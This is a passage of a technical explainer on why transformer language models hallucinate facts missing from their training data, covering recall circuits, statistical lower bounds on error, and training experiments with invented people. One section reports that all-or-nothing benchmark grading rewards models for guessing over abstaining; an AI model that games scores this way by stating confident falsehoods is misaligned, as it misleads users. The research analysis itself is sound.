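# Why transformer language models hallucinate when a fact is missing from their training data

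## How a transformer recalls a fact, and two accounts of why it invents one

In research on language models, a hallucination is a specific, plausible, false statement of fact that a model produces as if it were true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation later applied it to any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one. The paper itself defines a hallucination as output with at least one claim that is false according to a stated reference, which may be a document, a database or the real world. When a model answers a factual question without search or documents in the prompt, the reference is the real world, and the model can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights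 alone.

If a model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it has learned about nobody by that name, it can invent a sport or abstain by saying it does not know. When researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku about Batkin, it apologised and named no sport. They then artificially strengthened internal signals that normally accompany a familiar name and a known answer, and the model picked a seemingly random sport, such as chess. We therefore need to explain both where the invented sport comes from and why a network that can abstain sometimes does not.

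### From the prompt to the next token

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To produce an answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Inside a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. Every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, through several attention heads that work side by side, each with its own weights for choosing where to read and what to copy. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token's hidden state separately, with no view of the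 other tokens. For token *i* at layer *ℓ*, with *a* for the attention output and *m* for the MLP output:

*h*(*i*, *ℓ*) = *h*(*i*, *ℓ* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *ℓ*) + *m*(*i*, *ℓ*)

Because the hidden state is a running sum, researchers can delete or replace one contribution and measure how the model's answer changes. Most of what follows is based on experiments like this.

After the top layer, the network converts the last token's hidden state into a score *z*, called a logit, for every token *t* in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, *p*(*t*) = exp(*z*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*u*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *u*. The probabilities always add up to one, so the model cannot leave its output blank. A model with no record of Michael Batkin still gives every sport a probability, and "I don't know" becomes the most likely answer only if its tokens score higher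 than the names of sports.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ. A greedy answer doesn't show whether the model assigned it a probability of 95% or 30%.

A base model is trained only to continue text. Text that begins with an athlete's name and "plays the sport of" nearly always goes on to name a sport, so this training does little to teach the model to abstain. A post-trained model is trained further, for example on dialogues and on ratings of its replies, which can teach it to abstain.

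### The recall path

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a stored fact reaches the output. They used two base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), and about 1,200 prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership the relation, and Apple the attribute. The researchers kept only prompts the model completed correctly.

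Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where MLPs in the early layers add information related to the subject to the token's hidden state. The researchers tested this by converting intermediate hidden states into token scores, as if each were the final hidden state, and comparing the fifty highest-scoring tokens with words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the middle and upper layers, the share of matching tokens came close to 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30%.

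Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model predicts. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position read from the enriched subject and extract the attribute that the relation specifies. Blocking experiments revealed this order. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the non-subject tokens, the probability of the answer fell by 35 to 45%. When they blocked its attention to the subject, at somewhat higher layers, the probability fell by as much as 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer. In the subject's hidden state, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than copy its highest-ranked tokens.

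The model processes an invented name, such as "Michael Batkin", through the same steps. The early MLPs have no learned facts to add to the name's tokens, but the relation still reaches the last token. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so they did not measure what the model outputs for an invented name.

### What remains when the subject contributes nothing

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) offers a likely answer, based on the extraction stage in Pythia-2.8b, another base model. Because the hidden state is a sum, the researchers could compute how much each attention head adds to each token's score and split that amount by the part of the prompt the head was reading. They found four kinds of contribution. Subject heads read the name and raise the scores of things associated with it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, one such head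 raises "basketball" even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads read the relation and raise many answers of the right type, such as many sports, without raising the correct one more than the others. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last token behave much like relation heads. The correct attribute is the one that both the subject and relation contributions raise, so no single contribution has to determine the answer.

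In simplified form, the score of an answer *t* is

*z*(*t*) ≈ *S*(*t*) + *R*(*t*)

where *S* collects what the network reads from the subject and *R* what it reads from the relation. Some invented numbers show the consequence. Let the relation give football 2.0, basketball 1.8, tennis 1.5 and golf 1.0, and let the name of a known basketball player add 4 to basketball. Among these four sports, basketball then has a probability of 96%. Without the 4, football has 36%, basketball 29%, tennis 22% and golf 13%. Greedy decoding now answers "football" for every unknown athlete, and sampling gives a mixture. In both cases the output is fluent and of the right type, and a reader cannot tell from it that the subject's share was missing.

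This step from known to unknown subjects is an inference. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written set of facts, and for each one the model ranked the correct answer among its ten most likely continuations. They also report preliminary signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject. An unfamiliar name also rarely has no effect, because it consists of familiar pieces that may push the scores towards a nationality or a profession.

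In small theoretical models, what remains when a fact is missing depends on how the network recalls facts. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer, attention-only network can recall facts with a relation head that promotes all attributes of the requested type and a subject head that filters out those that do not belong to the subject. Without the filter, every attribute of that type remains. In the construction in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), the subject's own vector holds all its attributes, superimposed, and a small MLP selects one according to the relation. For a subject the network had never trained on, the MLP would presumably still select something, but the result would depend on whatever that subject's vector happened to contain and would vary from name to name.

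### Whether later work upholds the picture

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8b are small and old by the standards of 2026. Later studies of newer models support the same outline but complicate some details. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the subject with noise, then restored single components to see which ones brought the answer back. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs mattered most, which is consistent with the older work. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for this difference is somewhat uneven, because a second test that severed those attention layers barely changed the result. The tests agreed only after the researchers blocked the layers' output completely.

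Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. On 2,000 prompts per model, LLaMA 3.1 8B had processed the subject enough to answer after about layer 5 of 32 on average, and Qwen3 8B after about layer 8 of 36, which supports early enrichment. But each fact required several layers, often with unnecessary ones between them, and in about 80% of cases the researchers found another, deeper set that also worked. It is unknown whether a model uses these alternative sets without intervention. Still, their existence casts doubt on the idea that a fact is stored in one place, and therefore on any simple account of recall as a lookup that either finds the fact or doesn't.

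The additive finding has become part of the standard description. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) presents it as a refinement of the recall path but does not retest it. Choe and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues followed the older practice of selecting prompts that the model gets right, so their results also describe successful recall.

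### Absent, under-learned and unrecalled facts

A model can lack an answer for three reasons, and an experiment on one of them may say little about the others.

A fact is absent if no training document states it, as with Michael Batkin's sport or the birthdays of most private individuals. No prompt can retrieve such a fact, although a model may sometimes infer or guess it.

A fact is under-learned if the training data state it too rarely for the model to fix it in its weights. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measures recall of scholarly references across 38 models and finds that recall rises along an S-shaped curve, from a floor of "templated fabrication" to a ceiling, as the number of parameters and the topic's presence in the training data increase. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation in the 16 models to which it was fitted (*R*² = 0.599). Because recall depends partly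 on model size, a fact can be under-learned in a small model and well learned in a larger one trained on the same text, but increasing the model's size does not supply a fact missing from that text. Near the floor, an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell an absent fact from an under-learned one.

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) gives a clear example in models that answer questions wrongly in languages other than English. The researchers disabled the attention heads most important for the same kind of fact in English. Accuracy dropped sharply where the non-English answer had been correct, but almost nothing changed where it had been wrong, which suggests that the heads had not contributed to the wrong answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or a suitable vector to the hidden states, led the models to use these heads.

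Training can also cause this kind of failure. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proves for a theoretical model that further training on little-known facts can lead a network to ignore the subject's name and give a generic plausible answer, even when its weights encode the right one. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, further training on little-known facts led to lower factual accuracy than training on well-known ones. In the sum above, *S* exists but the network no longer uses it, and the output looks just like the output for an invented name.

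### The two accounts

According to the retrieval-failure account, a model errs because recall does not deliver a stored fact, or because the model does not act on the sign that nothing was found. In support of this account, experiments show that parts of the recall process can fail separately. Experimenters can remove an answer by blocking a route and restore it by reactivating the right heads. When a fact was never stored, there is nothing to deliver, so only the second kind of failure is possible. This narrower claim has some support. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, so something in the network evidently responds to unfamiliar names, and an invented answer would then be a lapse in a mechanism that works on other occasions.

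According to the pattern-completion account, a model that invents a fact is working normally, because it always continues with what its learned regularities make likely, whether or not it holds the specific fact. The right answer about Michael Jordan and an invented one about Michael Batkin come from the same sum, in which one term is large for Jordan and small for Batkin. Softmax must distribute all the probability among the possible next tokens, and regularities in the training text favour a sport after a question about sport. This explains why wrong answers so reliably have the right type and form, which calling them failures does not. Defenders of this account see abstention as another learned continuation, which post-training has made likely after names that look unfamiliar.

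Both accounts are compatible with the additive picture and may describe the same error in different words, but they differ on whether the network, when it errs, contains information that could have led to a better reply. That information could be the fact itself or a usable sign that the fact is missing. If the network contains it, the remedy is better access to it; otherwise, the model needs more data, an outside source, or training that gives it such a sign.

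### Five questions that tell them apart

1. Can another prompt or more reasoning bring out the right answer? If so, the model probably had the fact in store and recall had failed. A researcher has to allow for luck, because with four likely sports a few retries will often hit the right one, and for deduction, since a model may work out a fact it never stored. If no prompt succeeds, the fact may be absent or under-learned, and both accounts remain open.

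2. Does the wrong answer depend on the subject, or only on the relation? An answer that stays the same when the experimenter swaps one unknown name for another is what pattern completion from the relation alone would produce. The result of Ghosal and colleagues is a warning here, because a network can give such an answer while encoding the right one. Dependence on the subject is ambiguous as well: it may reflect partial knowledge of the person, or only the look of the surname.

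3. Do repeated samples agree or scatter? In the calculation with four sports, samples for an unknown athlete scatter. Had the relation favoured football much more strongly, they would have agreed on football with no knowledge behind it. Agreement therefore shows that the model's probabilities are concentrated, and it takes another test to show why. Samples in which the right answer keeps turning up, more often than it does for other subjects, point to a fact that the model has learned weakly or recalls unreliably.

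4. Does the network carry a sign of unfamiliarity? For absent facts the retrieval-failure account depends on this. It is not enough that a researcher can read from the hidden states whether a name is familiar, since the network itself may make no use of that information. Changing the sign artificially should also change whether the model answers. If there is no sign at all, the model has failed to notice nothing, and pattern completion is the simpler description.

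5. Is the wrong answer prominent in the training data? Pattern completion predicts that it is, at least among answers of the requested type. Retrieval failure by itself predicts nothing about which wrong answer appears, although a failed recall could well leave the most common one in front. Any test must also specify the kind of prominence, because a word can be frequent overall and still rare after the relation in question.

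The word "attractor" can mean two things. In the statistical sense, an attractor is an answer that the model gives to many different questions because it is prominent in the training data, such as the wrong answer "football" for the unknown athletes above. In the dynamical sense, which comes from the mathematics of systems that evolve step by step, it is a region of hidden-state space that states from different nearby starting points move into and then stay in. The dynamical sense applies to transformers only approximately, because their layers have different weights and are limited in number. A researcher can establish a statistical attractor by counting answers over many questions, but establishing a dynamical one requires disturbing the hidden states and checking whether they return. Neither kind implies the other, since hidden states that lie far apart can all give football the highest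 score, and a stable region can belong to an answer that hardly ever occurs in the training data.

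## Statistical theory: what training predicts for facts the model never saw

"Football" ranked first for the unknown athletes because the relation gave it the highest score. Training pushes that score towards a value that can be found with a short calculation.

### The answer that minimises the loss

At each token of the training text, the algorithm computes a loss of −log *g*, where *g* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 when *g* is 1 and grows without limit as *g* approaches 0. Now take a group of people whom the model cannot tell apart, because it has learned nothing about any of them individually and their surnames look alike. It has to use the same probabilities for all of them. If *p*(*a*) is the share of the group born in place *a*, and *g*(*a*) is the model's probability for that place, the average loss is

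−Σ *p*(*a*) log *g*(*a*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*g*(*a*))

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when *g*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) for every place. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the group. A network with enough capacity also learns some people individually and can predict their birthplaces much better than the group's frequencies do. For a new person with a similar surname, those frequencies remain the best prediction. When *S* is near zero in the sum *S* + *R*, the softmax reproduces them if *R*(*a*) equals log *p*(*a*) plus a constant.

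Suppose that 12% of the group were born in the capital, 8% in the second city, 5% in a third, and 1% in each of 75 small towns. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives the capital a probability of 12%. With greedy decoding, it answers "the capital" for every new person and is wrong 88% of the time. With sampling, its answers are spread over all 78 places and are right only about 3% of the time (0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05² + 75 × 0.01²). Greedy decoding thus turns a weak regularity into a single answer that is usually wrong, an attractor in the statistical sense.

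If the training text never answers such a question with "I don't know", abstaining would increase the loss. The matching model has an average loss of about 4.06, using natural logarithms. Moving half of its probability to "I don't know" would add log 2, raising the loss to about 4.75. Guessing uniformly over the 78 places would give a loss of only 4.36.

### Missing mass and facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a lower limit on how often a model trained in this way should be expected to state falsehoods. The limit holds for any architecture, even if the training data contain no errors. They consider *N* documents drawn independently from a source *p*, each with at most one statement of fact, and a model *g* that writes without a prompt. Their result applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what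 somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule.

Let *U* be the set of statements absent from the training data. The missing mass *p*(*U*) is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact that none of the *N* documents stated. Nobody can observe it directly, but the Good–Turing estimate approximates it with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. The estimate is the singleton rate *sr*, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *N*. It counts these facts because, if one document is removed from the collection, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when that fact appears once in the whole collection.

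The limit also depends on calibration. Sort all statements into groups to which the model gives nearly the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in each group, that probability equals the average true probability, *p*(*B*)/|*B*| for a group *B* with |*B*| members. Mis(*g*, *p*) measures the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1, as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between *g* and the group averages. With *F* for the set of false statements, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

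*g*(*F*) ≥ *sr* − Mis(*g*, *p*) − 3*e*^(−*s*)/ε − √(6 ln(6/ε)/*N*)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ε. The sparsity *s* measures how far falsehoods outnumber truths, with at most *e*^(−*s*) true statements for every false one. For a million documents and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 0.006, and the third is negligible if there are enough falsehoods. The bound is then approximately the singleton rate minus the miscalibration.

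The proof's regularity condition is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source. A calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly the total probability that the source gives them. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. If half of all lunch reports appear once in the training data, about half of the model's lunch reports will be false. By contrast, several documents usually mention each book or paper, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. In the terms used earlier, the real references are under-learned, which fits the finding in *Predictable Confabulations* that larger models recall more of them.

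The birthplace example violates the regularity condition, since an unseen statement that names the capital is twelve times as likely to be true as one that names a small town. Kalai and Vempala allow for mild violations, with a larger error term. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that the strict condition leaves a model almost no chance of producing a true statement it has not seen. They add a set of candidate statements, each true with a probability between α and β, and prove that the expected ratio of true to false output within this set lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If each candidate has a 12% chance of being true, the ratio is 0.12/0.88, or one correct guess for about seven wrong ones. When they trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, a higher singleton rate led to more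 correct predictions of results that the models could not have seen. The probability that a model gives to unseen statements therefore produces correct guesses, whether lucky or well-founded, as well as hallucinations.

### From generating statements to judging them

The 2023 bound leaves out prompts and abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, include both by comparing generation with an easier task, that of judging whether a given answer is valid. Divide all plausible strings into valid ones, *V*, and false ones, *F*. Build a test in which half of the items are valid strings drawn from *p* and half are random members of *F*. A language model can take this test if we count a string as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*F*|. Let *err*_iiv be the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), and let *err*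 = *g*(*F*) be the rate at which it generates falsehoods. Then

*err* ≥ 2 · *err*_iiv − |*V*|/|*F*| − δ

where δ = |*g*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)| and *A* is the set of strings above the threshold.

The proof bounds the model's rate of falsehoods separately above and below the test's probability threshold, 1/|*F*|. Each false string that the test wrongly accepts has a probability above the threshold, so if the test accepts a tenth of *F*, the model generates falsehoods from that tenth at least 10% of the time. If the valid strings that the test wrongly rejects make up a share *w* of the source, the model must place at least *w* − δ of its probability below the threshold. Valid strings can account for at most |*V*|/|*F*| of that probability, and the rest falls on falsehoods. The factor 2 appears because valid and false strings each make up half of the test.

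The gap δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If a model gave the strings in *A* too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor and renormalising would lower the loss. Measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. However, choosing among four letters is much easier than writing free text, so these results only indirectly support the assumption that δ is small.

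For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question *c* has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of all the others, and that the training text sometimes responds with "I don't know". The singleton rate now counts questions that the training data answer exactly once. With probability at least 99%,

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/min |*F*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *F*_c is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. For birthdays there are 364 of these.

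If there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, *sr* is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a calibrated base model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With a million examples and the same *sr*, the third term would be almost 12 points, and the lower bound would fall below 8%. The second half of the theorem is that some calibrated algorithm keeps its error rate below *sr* − *sr*/(max |*F*_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*, which is about 20.1% in the first example. For large data sets, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore close to the singleton rate.

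The 20% refers to new questions about people absent from the training data, where the unavoidable errors fall. The singletons are used to estimate how common such questions will be, and the model may have memorised all the singletons themselves. Real networks also fail to learn many facts that appear only once in the training data, which adds more errors. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as those people appear in the training text. Users who ask more often about private individuals will meet more errors.

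The theory assumes that birthdays follow no pattern, so wrong dates should be spread across the calendar, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Some birthplaces are more common than others, so wrong birthplaces should repeat more often. The singleton bound covers only how many errors there are, and the loss calculation predicts which wrong answers will be most common.

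### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on bigram models, which choose each item from the previous item alone and are small enough to control completely. They trained the models on 10,000 film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) and varied how often each record appeared. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false records rose less than the singleton rate partly because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

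They then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to a random subset of training records. Reweighting about 6% of the records halved the rate of false output in some cases. The results were less uniform for transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements in the model T5-small by roughly 40%, with little change in accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chat models than T5 is, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%. The bound implies only that a miscalibrated model may hallucinate less than a calibrated one, and the GPT-2 results show that miscalibration does not always reduce hallucination.

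### Giving up calibration, or adding data

A model might escape the bound by being miscalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that this helps only if the model also stops producing statements that were not in its training data. They say a model innovates if it gives the set *U* of such statements a positive probability *g*(*U*). A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training data are true by assumption. For the converse, suppose the source contains at most *K* true statements and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance of being true, so a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|.

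Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − ε,

*g*(*F*) ≥ *g*(*U*) · (1 − *K*/(ε|*U*|))

With a thousand truths, a million unseen statements and ε = 0.01, at least 90% of the model's output of unseen statements is false. A second, weaker bound, *g*(*U*)/(*K* + 1), holds with even higher probability. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false. Neither bound depends on the size of the training set, so more data helps only by reducing how often the model generates unseen statements.

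The near-equivalence is partly a matter of definition. In this framework, a statement is true if the source can produce it, and a model's correct inferences from its training data get no special treatment. In a less strict setting, Das and Srivastava trained word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models to judge the output. Innovation and hallucination again rose together, but the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the result provides little evidence about factual errors.

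In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a more optimistic theorem, that enough correct training data can push the probability of an error below any chosen level. They were responding to a different argument, from computability theory, that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Their proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for anything else. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. They set aside Kalai and Vempala's result because they take it to be about training data distributed differently from the real world, but it assumes a finite sample from the same distribution.

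The theorems do not conflict. The memorising program succeeds because, with enough data, it has seen almost every question, and it never makes up an answer to the rest. It cannot answer a question about a fact that no document states, since more text from the same source will never supply that fact.

### Why guessing survives post-training

All the lower bounds on calibrated models concern base models. A post-trained model can avoid hallucination by abstaining, and Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that models still guess because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention. In the birthplace example, guessing the capital earns 0.12 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Any chance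 of being right makes guessing the better choice, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine grade in this all-or-nothing way and give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit. They propose including a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.5, guessing the capital would earn 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76 points on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the diagnosis in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

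The arithmetic correctly identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but it does not measure how strongly benchmark scores shape post-training. Developers also train on other signals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to name a sport for Michael Batkin shows that such training can succeed at least sometimes.

### Different computations, the same error rate

None of these results identifies the computation that produces an error, because the bounds are compatible with both retrieval failure and pattern completion. A program that looks up each birthday in a table and picks a random date when it finds no entry satisfies the birthday bounds. A network that only adds up learned associations, and so has no lookup step that could fail, can satisfy them too. Miao and Kearns's bigram models have no mechanism for recalling a whole record, yet their errors rise with the singleton rate, as the theory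 suggests they should.

The loss calculation fits pattern completion more directly, because it explains why the model gives a common answer from the right group. But to minimise its loss, a base model must also distinguish names it has learned from names it hasn't, so that it can predict the stored fact for a learned name and the group's frequencies for any other. An internal signal of unfamiliarity could therefore develop in a model that never abstains, and post-training could later connect that signal to "I don't know".

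## Training experiments in which the missing facts are known

To find out whether such a signal develops, researchers need to know which names the model has never encountered. They can't be sure of this for a model trained on much of the web, where a birthplace may appear in a photo caption or follow from a sentence about a parent. Some researchers therefore invent people, assign each a random birthplace and employer, and train a network on text about only some of them. Because the attributes are random, those of the other people can't be inferred from the text. The researchers can also calculate how well a model could do without these facts.

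### Strangers in an invented population

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, invented 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They drew each birthplace from 800 equally likely cities. Each training text was a new biography of one person, assembled from sentence templates in random order. A transformer with 44 million parameters trained on about 32 biographies of each person. For each person, the researchers reserved some templates for testing, so the transformer could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

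They compared its loss with that of an ideal model that has learned how common each city is but nothing about any individual. This "no-knowledge baseline" is the frequency-matching solution from the loss calculation above, and for 800 equally likely cities it equals log 800, or about 6.7. A lower loss means that the network has learned something about individuals, while a higher loss means that it is overconfident. For example, a network that gives half of its probability to one city picked at random and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 7.4.

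Training went through three phases. The loss first fell quickly to the baseline, as the network learned which cities, universities and employers occur. It then stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before falling below the baseline as the network began to connect names with their attributes. During the plateau, attention shifted from the words that introduce the attribute to the person's name. When the researchers restarted training from scratch but supplied attention patterns from a network that was already past the plateau, the plateau disappeared. In the sum *S* + *R*, the network learned *R* first and made little progress on *S* until it attended to the name. The same phases appeared in transformers with up to 400 million parameters.

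Zucchet and colleagues also tested the network on 16,000 people whose names came from the same lists but who appeared in no biography. Shortly after the plateau, the network began to learn facts about the people in its training data. Learning these facts also made it confidently wrong about the unseen people, so its loss on them rose above the baseline at the same time.

The simplest version of pattern completion does not predict this. If a stranger's name had no effect, only *R* would remain and the loss would stay at the baseline. Either the name has an effect, or the network has begun to favour certain cities for all strangers, which is less likely because the training data favour no city. The effect plausibly comes from overlap between names. The researchers used 900 first names and 1,000 surnames, so roughly 70 people in the training data share a stranger's first name and about 64 share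 the surname. The network may give the stranger one of these people's attributes, but Zucchet and colleagues did not trace which people influenced the answers.

The network was still less confident about people it had not been trained on than about people it had learned. Its top answer had a lower average probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. This gives some sign that a person is unfamiliar, but the sign is too weak to prevent overconfident answers. These are averages over thousands of people and do not show how reliably anyone could sort individual answers. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary. They suspect that the gap would narrow if a network of the same size had to store more people, because the internal representations of different names would lie closer together.

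### When known facts suggest a missing one

In that population, no fact about a person predicts any other. But real facts are connected, and a model can use one to guess another. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, built such connections into their data. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements about people with invented names. One data set stated the city where each person lived and, for a fifth of the people, the language they spoke, which always matched the city. Other data sets used arbitrary links, such as between a country and a programming language, or a sport and a kind of music. The researchers then tested the models on the second attribute of the remaining people, which no training sentence had stated.

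For each person, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by probability, counting from 0, and averaged the rank of the answer that the link implied. For cities and their real languages, the averages lay between 0.00 and 0.13, so the models nearly always ranked the implied language first. Results for the arbitrary links were weaker and less consistent. Ranking the five answers of the right type first, but in random order, would give an average of 2, and 17 of the 20 results were better than that. The worst average was 4.55, from Qwen-2-7B when cities were paired with the wrong languages, which is about what a random order of all ten candidates would give. Where the models did learn a link, as few as four examples of each pairing could be enough.

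Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the facts that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in France. If the model then outputs that Raul codes in Java, it is hallucinating by the researchers' definition, because where people live does not determine which language they code in. But the fine-tuning data include no one who lives in France and codes in another language, so a person who had only those data might well make the same guess. The model would need knowledge from elsewhere to reject the inference.

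Huang and colleagues also explain why training produces these inferences. They studied a one-layer transformer in which one weight matrix extracts information from the tokens and another maps it to the output. This network learned to infer the missing attribute, but a version with the two matrices merged into one did not, even though it can represent everything the separate matrices can. The results differ because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, favours different solutions in the two cases. With separate matrices, it favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to be low when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

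A small table with rows for Alice and Raul and columns for "lives in France" and "codes in Java" illustrates the difference. Training sets both of Alice's entries and Raul's first entry to 1, but leaves Raul's second entry, *x*, open. The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, at *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. A preference for a small nuclear norm therefore copies Alice's pattern to Raul. Training a merged matrix instead favours a small sum of squared entries, which is lowest at *x* = 0, so Raul's second entry stays at 0.

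If the second column were "speaks French", the same preference would produce a correct inference. This is pattern completion, because the model has not failed to retrieve a stored fact, but it depends on what the model has learned about Raul and not on the relation alone. Weakening the mechanism would prevent some false answers but also some true ones.

### Rare facts behind common ones

A model can also give a frequent fact in place of a rarer one that shares part of its wording or conditions, an effect known as knowledge overshadowing. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this effect by fine-tuning five models on unbalanced sets of invented facts. The prompts in each set shared some wording, but a common condition led to one answer and a rare condition to another. The common condition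 appeared 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as often as the rare one. They then counted how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt.

They report a relative rate, *R* = HR/RR. HR is the share of rare prompts that receive the common answer, and RR is the share of common prompts that receive it, correctly. If a model answers 80% of common prompts correctly and gives the same answer to 40% of rare ones, *R* is 50%. At 100%, the words that distinguish the two prompts have no effect on how often the common answer appears. The rates rose with the imbalance in every task:

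| Task and model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event, Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Time of an event, Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Place of an event, Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Place of an event, Pythia-410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Random token sequences, Llama-2-7B | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
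| Random token sequences, Pythia-410M | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |

A second paper turned this trend into a formula. For Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens and fitted

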